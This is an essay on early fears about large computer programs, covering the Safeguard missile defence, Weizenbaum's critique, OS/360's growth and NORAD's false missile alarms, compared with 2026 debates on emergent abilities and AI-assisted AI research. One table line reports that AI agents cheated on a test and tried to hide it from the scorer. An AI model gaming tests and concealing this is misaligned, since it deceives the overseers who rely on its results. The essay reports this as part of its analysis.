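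A better reply was that McCracken's 90 per cent was too strict a standard for defending missile silos. Harold Agnew, a weapons designer at Los Alamos, argued that it was much easier to defend silos and command centres than the whole country. The atmosphere slows light decoys more than warheads, so a defence that waits until late in the flight can tell them apart more easily. It can also ignore any warhead that is going to miss the silos. A silo defence can let some warheads through as long as enough missiles survive to retaliate, whereas a city's defence fails if even one gets through. A Defense Department review at the end of 1969 estimated that with four sites, 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 warheads.

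Supporters also argued that the country must not let the Soviet Union take the lead. The Crimson attributed this argument to Brennan and Johnson, two advocates of the ABM. Donald Brennan argued for the system in IEEE Spectrum (1969), alongside an article against it by George Rathjens, formerly of ARPA. The Soviet lead was a reason to want a missile defence, but it does little to address programmers' doubts that this one would work.

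In private the administration was less confident. Spinardi quotes a memorandum in which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, reported an Army finding that the first phase of Safeguard would save only about 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out Soviet attack. Much of the trouble was unrelated to software. Each site depended on one large, vulnerable radar, and its interceptors would be useless if an early warhead destroyed that radar. The administration was also accused of overstating its expert support. *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who advise the government, quotes Sidney Drell, who served on a committee that reviewed Safeguard. Drell complained that the Pentagon's head of research had credited the committee with recommendations it never made.

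On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on a measure that could have stopped Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved it. The programme then kept fairly well to its budget and schedule, and by Spinardi's account each component, including the software, apparently passed its tests. Computer Professionals Against ABM had said the computer probably could not be made to work at all, which on this evidence was too pessimistic. But few people thought that the tests, or the specifications behind them, reflected what a large nuclear attack would require. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the administration that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but that its military contribution would be "very slight".

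The site in North Dakota became fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to close it, and it went out of service in February 1976. Nobody ever attacked it, so Licklider's main prediction remains untested.

### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

Weizenbaum was best known for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in the program, which disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain jobs even if they could, partly because nobody understood the largest programs.

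These programs had grown as new programmers patched work that others had left behind, and he did not think they had become clever. Suppose a programmer makes an air defence program ignore slow echoes, to filter out birds. Years later, another programmer finds that some helicopters have disappeared from the screen and adds an exception for them. A third wants to delete the original rule, but the programmer who wrote it has left and nobody knows what else now depends on it, so the third programmer keeps the rule and adds another exception.

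Weizenbaum concluded from this sort of history that nobody can know the rules by which such a program reaches its results, so nobody can properly judge them. He also concluded that the program can only grow, because any substantial change may break the whole thing and so becomes too risky. Wiener had warned that people might understand a machine's reasoning too late to stop it, but Weizenbaum thought they might never understand it.

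Authority can pass to a program like this without anyone deciding that it should. An organisation installs the program to help its staff and gradually arranges its work around the output. The people who could do the job without it retire. Eventually, an official who distrusts a result has no other way to get one, and nobody will take responsibility for rejecting it. In Weizenbaum's version, the machine need not be good at policy. This route is more ordinary than the one C. M. Cade described in 1966, in which governments knowingly hand policy to a superior machine because they fear their rivals.

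His most striking military example was the secret bombing of Cambodia, which began in March 1969. In his account, the Pentagon's computers turned genuine air-strike reports into false ones that hid where the bombs had fallen. Senior officials allowed to see the secret reports believed them, partly because they came from a computer. He quoted Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complaining that people had become slaves to computers.

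The example is good evidence that people trust a computer's output too easily, but weak evidence about incomprehensible programs. The people who arranged the deception knew what they wanted the records to show. Hal Knight, a former Air Force major, told a Senate committee in 1973 that he had destroyed the real target records at his radar site and sent in false reports. A clerk could have filed those reports on paper. In his remark, Moorer also blamed the machines for something people had done, much like the officials in *God and Golem* who hide behind a device they do not understand.

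*What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, illustrates Weizenbaum's point with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. Better documentation would help an engineer who inherits 20 years of patches, but it would do little to explain a single move, because even a short and perfectly documented chess program can examine far too many positions for anyone to check.

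Software specialists shared some of Weizenbaum's concern. In *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, Belady and Lehman quote the software engineer Barry Boehm, who observed that people increasingly trusted a "proliferating mass of software" and listed defence systems among his examples.

### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, attacked Weizenbaum's book in a 1976 review. He thought Weizenbaum was using computers to support the view of technology critics such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong. He also complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his position hard to determine. McCarthy also worried that if a vague moral objection was enough to condemn a line of research, officials or political movements could use it to stop whatever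 they disliked.

The fear that nobody understands a particular program is reasonable, and an engineer can investigate whether it is true. Weizenbaum often moved from this fear to the moral claim that no computer should ever do the job. That claim needs a separate argument, because it also covers programs that people understand very well. If the problem is that nobody understands the programs, a government could require simpler programs and better records without banning computers from the work.

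McCarthy also warned outside readers that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum called this "bizarre and absurd". He replied that if the book had one main point, it was that no single perspective, whether scientific, religious or political, was enough to understand the world.

Benjamin Kuipers (1976), then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, thanked McCarthy in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* for a review he thought very well done. But he added that the book raised important concerns, which Weizenbaum had obscured with harsh and sometimes shrill accusations against researchers. The account of patching seems to be one of the concerns worth keeping. Even if McCarthy was right about science, morality and Weizenbaum's style, programs could still grow until nobody understood them, and measurement can partly settle whether they do.

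### How OS/360 grew

OS/360 was about twelve years old when Belady and Lehman published their study, and IBM had issued more than twenty releases. It was not a defence program, but IBM had records of its growth. Frederick Brooks, who had managed its early development, admitted in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that it was late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

Belady and Lehman measured the program in modules, the separate pieces from which programmers built it. For each release they counted the modules in the whole system and the modules that programmers had "handled", or worked on, since the previous one. Individual releases varied a lot, but two formulas fitted the general trend. If *R* is the number of the release,

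modules in the system = 760 + 200*R*

share of modules handled = 0.14 + 0.0012*R*²

They also found that programmers handled about eleven modules a day throughout the system's life, despite large changes in staff, tools and methods. The table shows what these results imply, using figures calculated from the formulas rather than IBM's counts.

| Release | Modules in the system | Share handled | Modules handled | Days needed at 11 a day |
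|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 14% | 136 | 12 |
| 5 | 1,760 | 17% | 299 | 27 |
| 10 | 2,760 | 26% | 718 | 65 |
| 15 | 3,760 | 41% | 1,542 | 140 |
| 20 | 4,760 | 62% | 2,951 | 268 |

Between the first release and the twentieth, the system grew about fivefold, while the work for each release grew more than twentyfold. If the trend had continued, programmers would have had to work on every module by about release 27, and the formula fails beyond that point. Releases often overlapped, so the last column is only a rough guide, but the actual intervals between releases did get longer.

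Growing too fast also caused trouble. The system usually gained fewer than 400 modules in a release, but it exceeded that three times. The first time, IBM had to issue an unplanned release to clean up the result. The other two led to delays and disappointing performance, and after release 20 the system split into at least two, which was also unplanned.

Belady and Lehman summed up their findings in three "laws". A program that people use keeps changing until it is cheaper to freeze it and start again. Its disorder, which they called entropy, increases unless somebody works to reduce it. Its growth may look erratic from one release to the next, but it is smooth over the long run.

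The evidence for rising disorder is less direct than the name suggests. Belady and Lehman measured complexity by the share of modules handled, which they admitted was "clearly inadequate". The share could rise because the program had become so tangled that a change in one place required changes in many others, or because managers put more ambitious changes into later releases. The formulas rest on only 21 observations of one system, although data from a second, smaller IBM system and from a programming group outside the company showed similar trends.

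They also built a simple model to explain why repairs might make a program harder to repair. In each round of work, programmers remove some faults and create others. Some of the remaining faults date from the original design, some came from fixing those, and some came from fixing the fixes. The number of possible histories doubles each round, so by the seventh stage there are 64, even if the number of faults never changes. To repair a fault properly, a programmer may need to know its history.

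This explains why a steady number of known faults can be misleading, but the process does not go as far as the model predicts. By the twentieth stage the model gives 524,288 possible histories, but a program with 1,000 faults could contain at most 1,000 of them.

### Growth that slows itself down

OS/360 grew beyond its first specification. Lehman (1980) later explained that programmers add new abilities on top of a program's existing structure, without redesigning the whole, often to meet needs that people had not recognised earlier in its life. But somebody wanted each new ability by the time a programmer added it. The program did not acquire any by itself, so this was not unplanned capability growth, although nobody planned the faults, the delays or the eventual split.

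People made every change, and the system would have stayed as it was if they had stopped, so this was not self-improvement either. The system was also becoming harder to improve. *Lehman and Belady*, a slide summarising their work, notes that programmers spent less and less effort on the original design flaws and more and more on flaws that earlier fixes had introduced.

Another of Belady and Lehman's models contrasts most clearly with I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Good thought that each improvement would make the next one easier. In this model, a larger program produces more errors, and repairing them leaves programmers less time to extend it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the programmers work 1,000 hours a week and create one error for every 10 hours they work, each module produces another 0.2 errors a week, and each error takes 2 hours to repair.

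A program with 1,000 modules has 300 errors a week, 100 from the programmers' work and 200 from the modules. Repairs take 600 hours and leave 400 for new work. At 2,000 modules there are 500 errors, repairs take all 1,000 hours, and the program stops growing. If managers then cut the working time to 800 hours, the programmers can keep up with only 1,600 of the 2,000 modules, and unrepaired errors accumulate.

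Managers can postpone this by paying for work that adds nothing new, such as documentation, training and restructuring. Belady and Lehman thought it hard to motivate people to do such work because it brings no direct short-term benefit. In their simulations, managers neglected it until progress slowed alarmingly, did enough to recover, and then neglected it again.

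## False alarms in the missile warning system, 1960 to 1980

Safeguard's critics feared errors that would appear only in a real attack. The missile warning system, which stayed in service after Safeguard closed, produced several serious errors when there was no attack. It could not fire weapons, but commanders relied on its displays to decide whether to ready bombers for take-off, and a president would have relied on them to decide whether to retaliate.

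In the three best-known false alarms, a radar system had no adequate check for echoes from the Moon (1960), test data reached a live display (1979), and a cheap chip failed (1980). None of them involved a program that had learned anything or redesigned itself.

### How a warning reached commanders

By the late 1970s, satellites detected the heat of rocket motors and radars tracked the missiles. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, collected the data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some radars also sent data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's figures with the sensors' own signals.

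A land-based missile took half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. When a signal needed checking, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If the threat looked possible, they called a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president.

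*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counts the warning system's conference calls. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Only four incidents in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

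Two of the four false alarms began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the system reported a missile launch off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, got the call at four in the morning. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) quotes him as wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared at first to be heading for the United States.

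### The Moon over Norway, 5 October 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System began with a radar station at Thule in Greenland, and other stations followed in Alaska and Britain. On 5 October 1960 the new radar at Thule detected the Moon rising over Norway and reported it as dozens of incoming Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the computer matches each echo to the latest pulse, it calculates far too short a distance to the Moon. This probably caused the error at Thule.

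Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds (an invented rate) and the Moon is 387,000 kilometres away. The Moon's echo takes 2.58 seconds to return, or 64.5 pulse intervals, so it arrives 0.02 seconds after the most recent pulse. A radio signal can travel 3,000 kilometres and back in that time, so a computer that matches the echo to the most recent pulse reports an object 3,000 kilometres away, a plausible distance for a missile.

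Changing the interval between pulses would expose the mistake. With a pulse every 0.05 seconds, the Moon in this example would seem to be 4,500 kilometres away, whereas a real missile's apparent distance would not change. Engineers could also have made the computer reject echoes from the Moon's known position. It is not clear which remedy the Air Force chose.

Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, credits Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, with the decision to call off the alert. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and Slemon doubted that the Soviets would launch a massive strike while he was there. This was a good reason to doubt the radar, but it applied only during Khrushchev's visit.

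The sources disagree about how serious the incident was. Gulf News, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that NORAD went to its highest alert level. National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) mentions only that people quickly understood the report to be false. This calmer account is probably more reliable because it draws on declassified records, including a secret official history from 1975. No detailed timeline of the morning is as well supported as the accounts of the later episodes.

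### Test data on a live display, 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD was still developing its 427M computer system on the machines that handled real warnings. It had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the warning display in Cheyenne Mountain, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. Screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later National Security Archive posting.

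Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what happened next in a memorandum to Carter, which Odom forwarded to his superior in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong, and officers at NORAD began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had found no submarine missiles, although the display showed more than 200. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and the final verdict of a false alarm came less than six minutes after the first warning, according to Brown.

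The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, and says the test data was on the live system for three minutes. The two totals may measure different things, since the officers could have agreed that the alarm was false before NORAD formally ruled out an attack.

Meanwhile ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president could direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown insisted that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists later described missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown's account of the nuclear forces is probably more accurate. He had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he was writing in secret to someone who could check his claims, and he admitted that the fighters and the command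 post had taken off. The Union's detail about bomber crews may come from June 1980, when crews did board their planes.

Reporters heard that somebody had caused the false alarm by loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the test software was already running and its output "inexplicably" moved to the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported in March that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

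Brown had already told Carter in November that NORAD had made a repeat impossible by banning anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning. The ban would work only if people followed it and if the connection was really the problem. NORAD later made a more convincing change by moving testing to a separate site in Colorado Springs, where test data had no route to the live displays. The move cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

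The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, privately complained to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about it. Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

### A chip that changed zeros to twos, June 1980

Seven months later, on 28 May 1980, the displays again showed missiles that did not exist. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at the reserve centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to investigate.

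A much longer false alarm followed early on 3 June. The analyst Pavel Podvig reconstructed it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using the Senate report, a memorandum to Carter and NORAD's chronology. The table is based on his reconstruction and uses Eastern time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
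| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC changes its alert posture; around this time its display clears and crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
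| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater listed three reasons why the officers doubted the displays. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts had different figures. At one point the Pentagon's display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

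The officers' response is harder to explain. If they had all concluded that the warning was false, they had no obvious reason to call a more serious conference ten minutes after the first. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thought this explanation far too generous. NORAD had already judged the information false when the second conference set off further steps, including the take-off of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The president's airborne command post taxied into position near Washington but did not take off.

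The fault was in a small computer that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. To test the lines, it constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so a count of 000 could become 002, 200 or 220. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, as Brown explained to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), so officers in Cheyenne Mountain could not see what the computer was sending.

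A single wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2, because 0 is 0000 in binary and 2 is 0010. Podvig points out that random twos do not account for the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the 6 that appeared on a Pentagon screen on 6 June. Two wrong bits would turn 0000 into 0110, which is 6, or 1001, which is 9, so a worse fault in the same place might explain those numbers. This is a guess, and the experts who blamed the chip were not completely certain either.

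A simple check could have caught the error from the faulty chip, which cost about 46 cents. The sender could add up the digits in each message and attach the total. If a fault then changed 000 to 200, the digits would add up to 2 but the attached total would still be 0, and the receiving computer could reject the message. Real systems apply a similar principle with more elaborate arithmetic, because two errors can cancel out in a plain sum. GAO blamed the June alarms partly on insufficient checks of outgoing messages.

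### The alarm of 6 June

After the first alarm, NORAD installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. The program missed it on the afternoon of 6 June, when SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the screen in Maryland showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to start their engines again. Less than four minutes after the false display appeared, NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the display appeared.

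The repeat on 6 June was at least partly deliberate. Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June arrangement, hoping to reproduce the mistake. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Both statements can be true if Brown meant tests done after 6 June. GAO listed 6 June among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) puts the incident below that level. The memorandum is more likely to be right because it was written that day.

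NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. NORAD also replaced the zero-filled warnings with ordinary test messages, added checks on outgoing messages and installed a display of what it was sending. It changed SAC's instructions as well. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), recorded that SAC would now wait to change its bombers' posture until NORAD had medium or high confidence in the warning, or until the sensors themselves showed missiles.

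The best-known story about the false alarms may also date from June. In his memoirs, the former White House official Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The hour and the jump from about 200 missiles to about 2,000 fit June. But Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, blamed an exercise tape, which fits November. He may have combined the two incidents.

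### Why these were not learning machines

The fault of 3 June returned three days later, and the computers had not improved in the meantime. People wrote the program that was supposed to catch the fault, and when it failed, people changed the equipment and procedures. The sudden jump to 2,020 missiles was unplanned, but it made the system worse at its job. NORAD's computers fell short of their makers' expectations, unlike the computer in *Colossus*, which is dangerous because it exceeds them.

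The alarms have more in common with the worries about large programs than with the fear that computers would improve themselves. GAO counted 84 computers and over 10 million instructions in 427M, about 40 times as many instructions as in the first operational version of SAGE. The system was five years late. Its size did not cause the chip to fail, and an engineer could explain in a few sentences how a zero became a two. The November 1979 alarm is a better example of a system that people could not fully understand, because a formal investigation ended without agreement on the cause.

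### Did the safeguards work?

Brown thought the November alarm was reassuring overall. He praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". He later told Carter that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious", but he still trusted the human safeguards. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the system as a whole had worked, because people correctly judged the false information and prevented any irrevocable step.

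There is good evidence for this view. Satellites and radars detect missiles in different ways, so a display fault would not normally produce matching signals from both. The steps SAC took were also reversible. Crews could switch their engines off again, and sending bombers to attack required many more decisions by senior leaders.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more pessimistic explanation of such failures. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways that designers do not foresee and are "tightly coupled", meaning that one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts and interactions. For example, the false warnings came from the messages full of zeros, which were meant to show that the lines were working.

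Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alarms might have ended worse during a crisis or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time. He also thought officials blamed cheap chips and misplaced tapes because they were reluctant to admit that the organisation itself had failed.

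A rough calculation shows how often a fault and a real launch might coincide. NORAD told the senators that its equipment might send false information two or three times a year. Suppose it happens three times, and each fault causes confusion for 30 minutes. Suppose also that there are 100 worrying detections a year, spread at random, and that officers need 10 minutes to dismiss each one. A detection will overlap a particular fault if it begins in the 10 minutes before the fault or the 30 minutes during it. The expected number of overlaps in a year is

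3 × 100 × 40 / 525,600 = 0.023,

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. That is about one overlap every 44 years. An overlap would not mean war, since the two signals would probably disagree about the number and direction of the missiles. But officers would lose their strongest reason for doubt, which was that the sensors showed nothing at all. The calculation also assumes that faults and launches are independent. In a crisis both sides might move forces and test equipment more often, and officers would be readier to believe a warning.

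Making officers more sceptical also raises the risk that they will dismiss a real warning. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers could have recognised a real attack that began with a burst of false data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a genuine one.

The record supports Brown and the senators about what happened in 1979 and 1980, but it gives little reason for confidence about the future. These incidents happened outside an acute crisis, and each time the sensors contradicted the display. Sagan and Perrow were right that the errors would continue. In 1985 GAO found that false events "have not stopped", despite the repairs. None of these events led to a nuclear launch, so Sagan and Perrow's view is better supported as a prediction about faults than about war.

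### Rules on human control of nuclear launch

Under command post procedures in 1980, SAC's duty officer could order crews to their aircraft, but only senior civilian and military leaders could order them to attack. The Soviet Union went further towards automation in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, though a launch still depended on a few people in a deep bunker. If nuclear weapons had exploded and this group had lost contact with the country's leaders, it could fire rockets that transmitted launch orders to missiles in their silos.

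The Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of that decision. The following month the annual defence authorisation act made it American policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action.

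Of these three commitments, the provision in the act is the firmest guide to the American position in 2026, because only Congress can repeal it. A new administration can replace a posture review, and the statement with China is not a treaty. The provision is still a statement of policy, however, and it does not ban artificial intelligence from processing warnings.

Podvig doubts that such a rule guarantees much by itself. On 3 June 1980 people were in charge at every stage, and they still followed their checklists and raised the alert level after NORAD had told them there was no attack. They could at least compare the numbers on the screen with sensor readings. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead. An officer could still have telephoned NORAD, but the call would have settled little if nobody there knew how the program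 had reached its conclusion.

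## How the old fears compare with today's debate about unplanned capability growth

The AI program that Podvig imagined on a command post's screen was a kind of software that NORAD did not have in 1980. Programmers had written every rule its computers followed. A large language model, the kind of program behind most AI systems of 2026, gets nearly all its behaviour from training. It learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text, and further training then rewards it for useful answers and finished tasks. The companies that make these models also use them to help build the next ones.

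Several of the old arguments were about machines that could learn widely or help design their successors. No such machine existed then, so the arguments rested on conjecture. There is now some evidence to compare them with.

| Old argument | Today's version | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine does only what people have told it to do (the Lovelace objection) | Companies can foresee what their models will be able to do | Models have abilities that nobody wrote into them, and researchers disagree about how sudden the gains are |
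| Machines that design better machines will cause an explosion (Good) | AI that helps with AI research will speed up its own improvement | One company's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, but the process does not yet seem able to sustain itself |
| A machine will pursue a badly chosen score at any cost (Wiener) | Models pursue the test score instead of the task | AI agents have cheated on a test and tried to hide it from the scorer |
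| Nobody understands the largest programs (Weizenbaum) | Nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights | Researchers can see some changes inside models but often cannot connect them with behaviour |
| Competition will make nations hand policy to machines (Cade) | Competition will make companies automate their research | AI does more of the research every few months, although several companies support a slowdown |

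### Abilities that nobody wrote

Developers of a language model write the rule for adjusting its weights and choose its training text, but nobody writes a procedure for translating French or adding large numbers. In this respect the model resembles Samuel's checkers program. But Samuel chose the task and supplied all 38 features his program could consider, whereas developers of a language model often find out what it can do by testing it afterwards.

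In June 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities also arrive suddenly. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea from physics to sociology, quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, beyond which their scores rose well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised programming tasks among these abilities.

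If this is right, a company cannot predict what a larger model will do by testing a small one. It would discover each new ability only after building the model that had it, which is very close to the old fear that machines would outgrow their specifications.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. Suppose the answer to a test question is a ten-digit number, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability *p*¹⁰.

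| Model, smallest first | Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |

*All figures are invented.*

On a test of 100 questions, models A and B would usually get one answer right or none, while E would get about 35. The accuracy for each digit rises by the same ten points at every step, so someone who had measured it in the first three models could have predicted E's result quite well. Someone who saw only the test scores might conclude that the ability appeared around model D.

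Schaeffer's reply is persuasive for tasks like this one, but it is less clear that it covers every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found that some abilities appeared only when the loss fell to a tipping point, and that smoother scoring did not remove the tipping point. They therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by a model's loss instead of its size. This definition could help a company predict when a larger model will gain an ability that researchers have already seen in other models. It is much less useful for an ability that no model has shown, because nobody knows where its tipping point is.

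*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in small models too. Other researchers have followed a single model through its training, so any jump they find cannot be due to differences between models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also found sharp transitions in smooth measures and in models' internal representations, but they still often cannot tell which changes in behaviour reflect a change in how the model works.

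*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a more modest explanation of the new abilities, which is that larger models simply become better at using the examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. If so, dozens of apparently new abilities may mostly be uses of these two general ones, which improve fairly predictably.

That work also notes that some researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, and apply the word to abilities such as analogical and legal reasoning. An ability can be emergent in this sense even if it improves slowly and everyone expects it. This meaning is the most relevant to the Lovelace objection. The dispute about metrics hardly affects it, because even if Schaeffer were right about every jump, nobody would have written the procedure that a model uses to add two numbers.

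Samuel's argument that a machine's behaviour follows from instructions and data that people supplied is still true of today's models. It is less reassuring than it was for his checkers program, because he could print that program's 16 weights and see how much each feature of the board counted. There is now much better evidence for Wiener's point that makers may not foresee what their machine will do. But the evidence on emergence concerns abilities that models learned in training, and people decided to build and train each larger model, so it does not show a machine improving itself.

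### How much research AI now does

Good could only speculate about an intelligence explosion, but several companies now say how much of their AI research their own models do.

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began publishing an index of AI's role in its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without a person. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

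Anthropic based the figures on its own Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries a risk. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact share is doubtful.

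We also can't infer much about the speed of research from this share. If AI could finish 26 per cent of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to save time on much of the remaining work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows how uneven the help can be. The company estimates that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) succeeded at 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The slowest of these three kinds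 of work may therefore limit the pace of a project that needs them all.

### Whether the pace has doubled

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed of improvement more directly. Its researchers examined confidential data at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October and published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

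METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On the simplest reading, the pace rose by 0.9, from 1 to 1.9, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9. The pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

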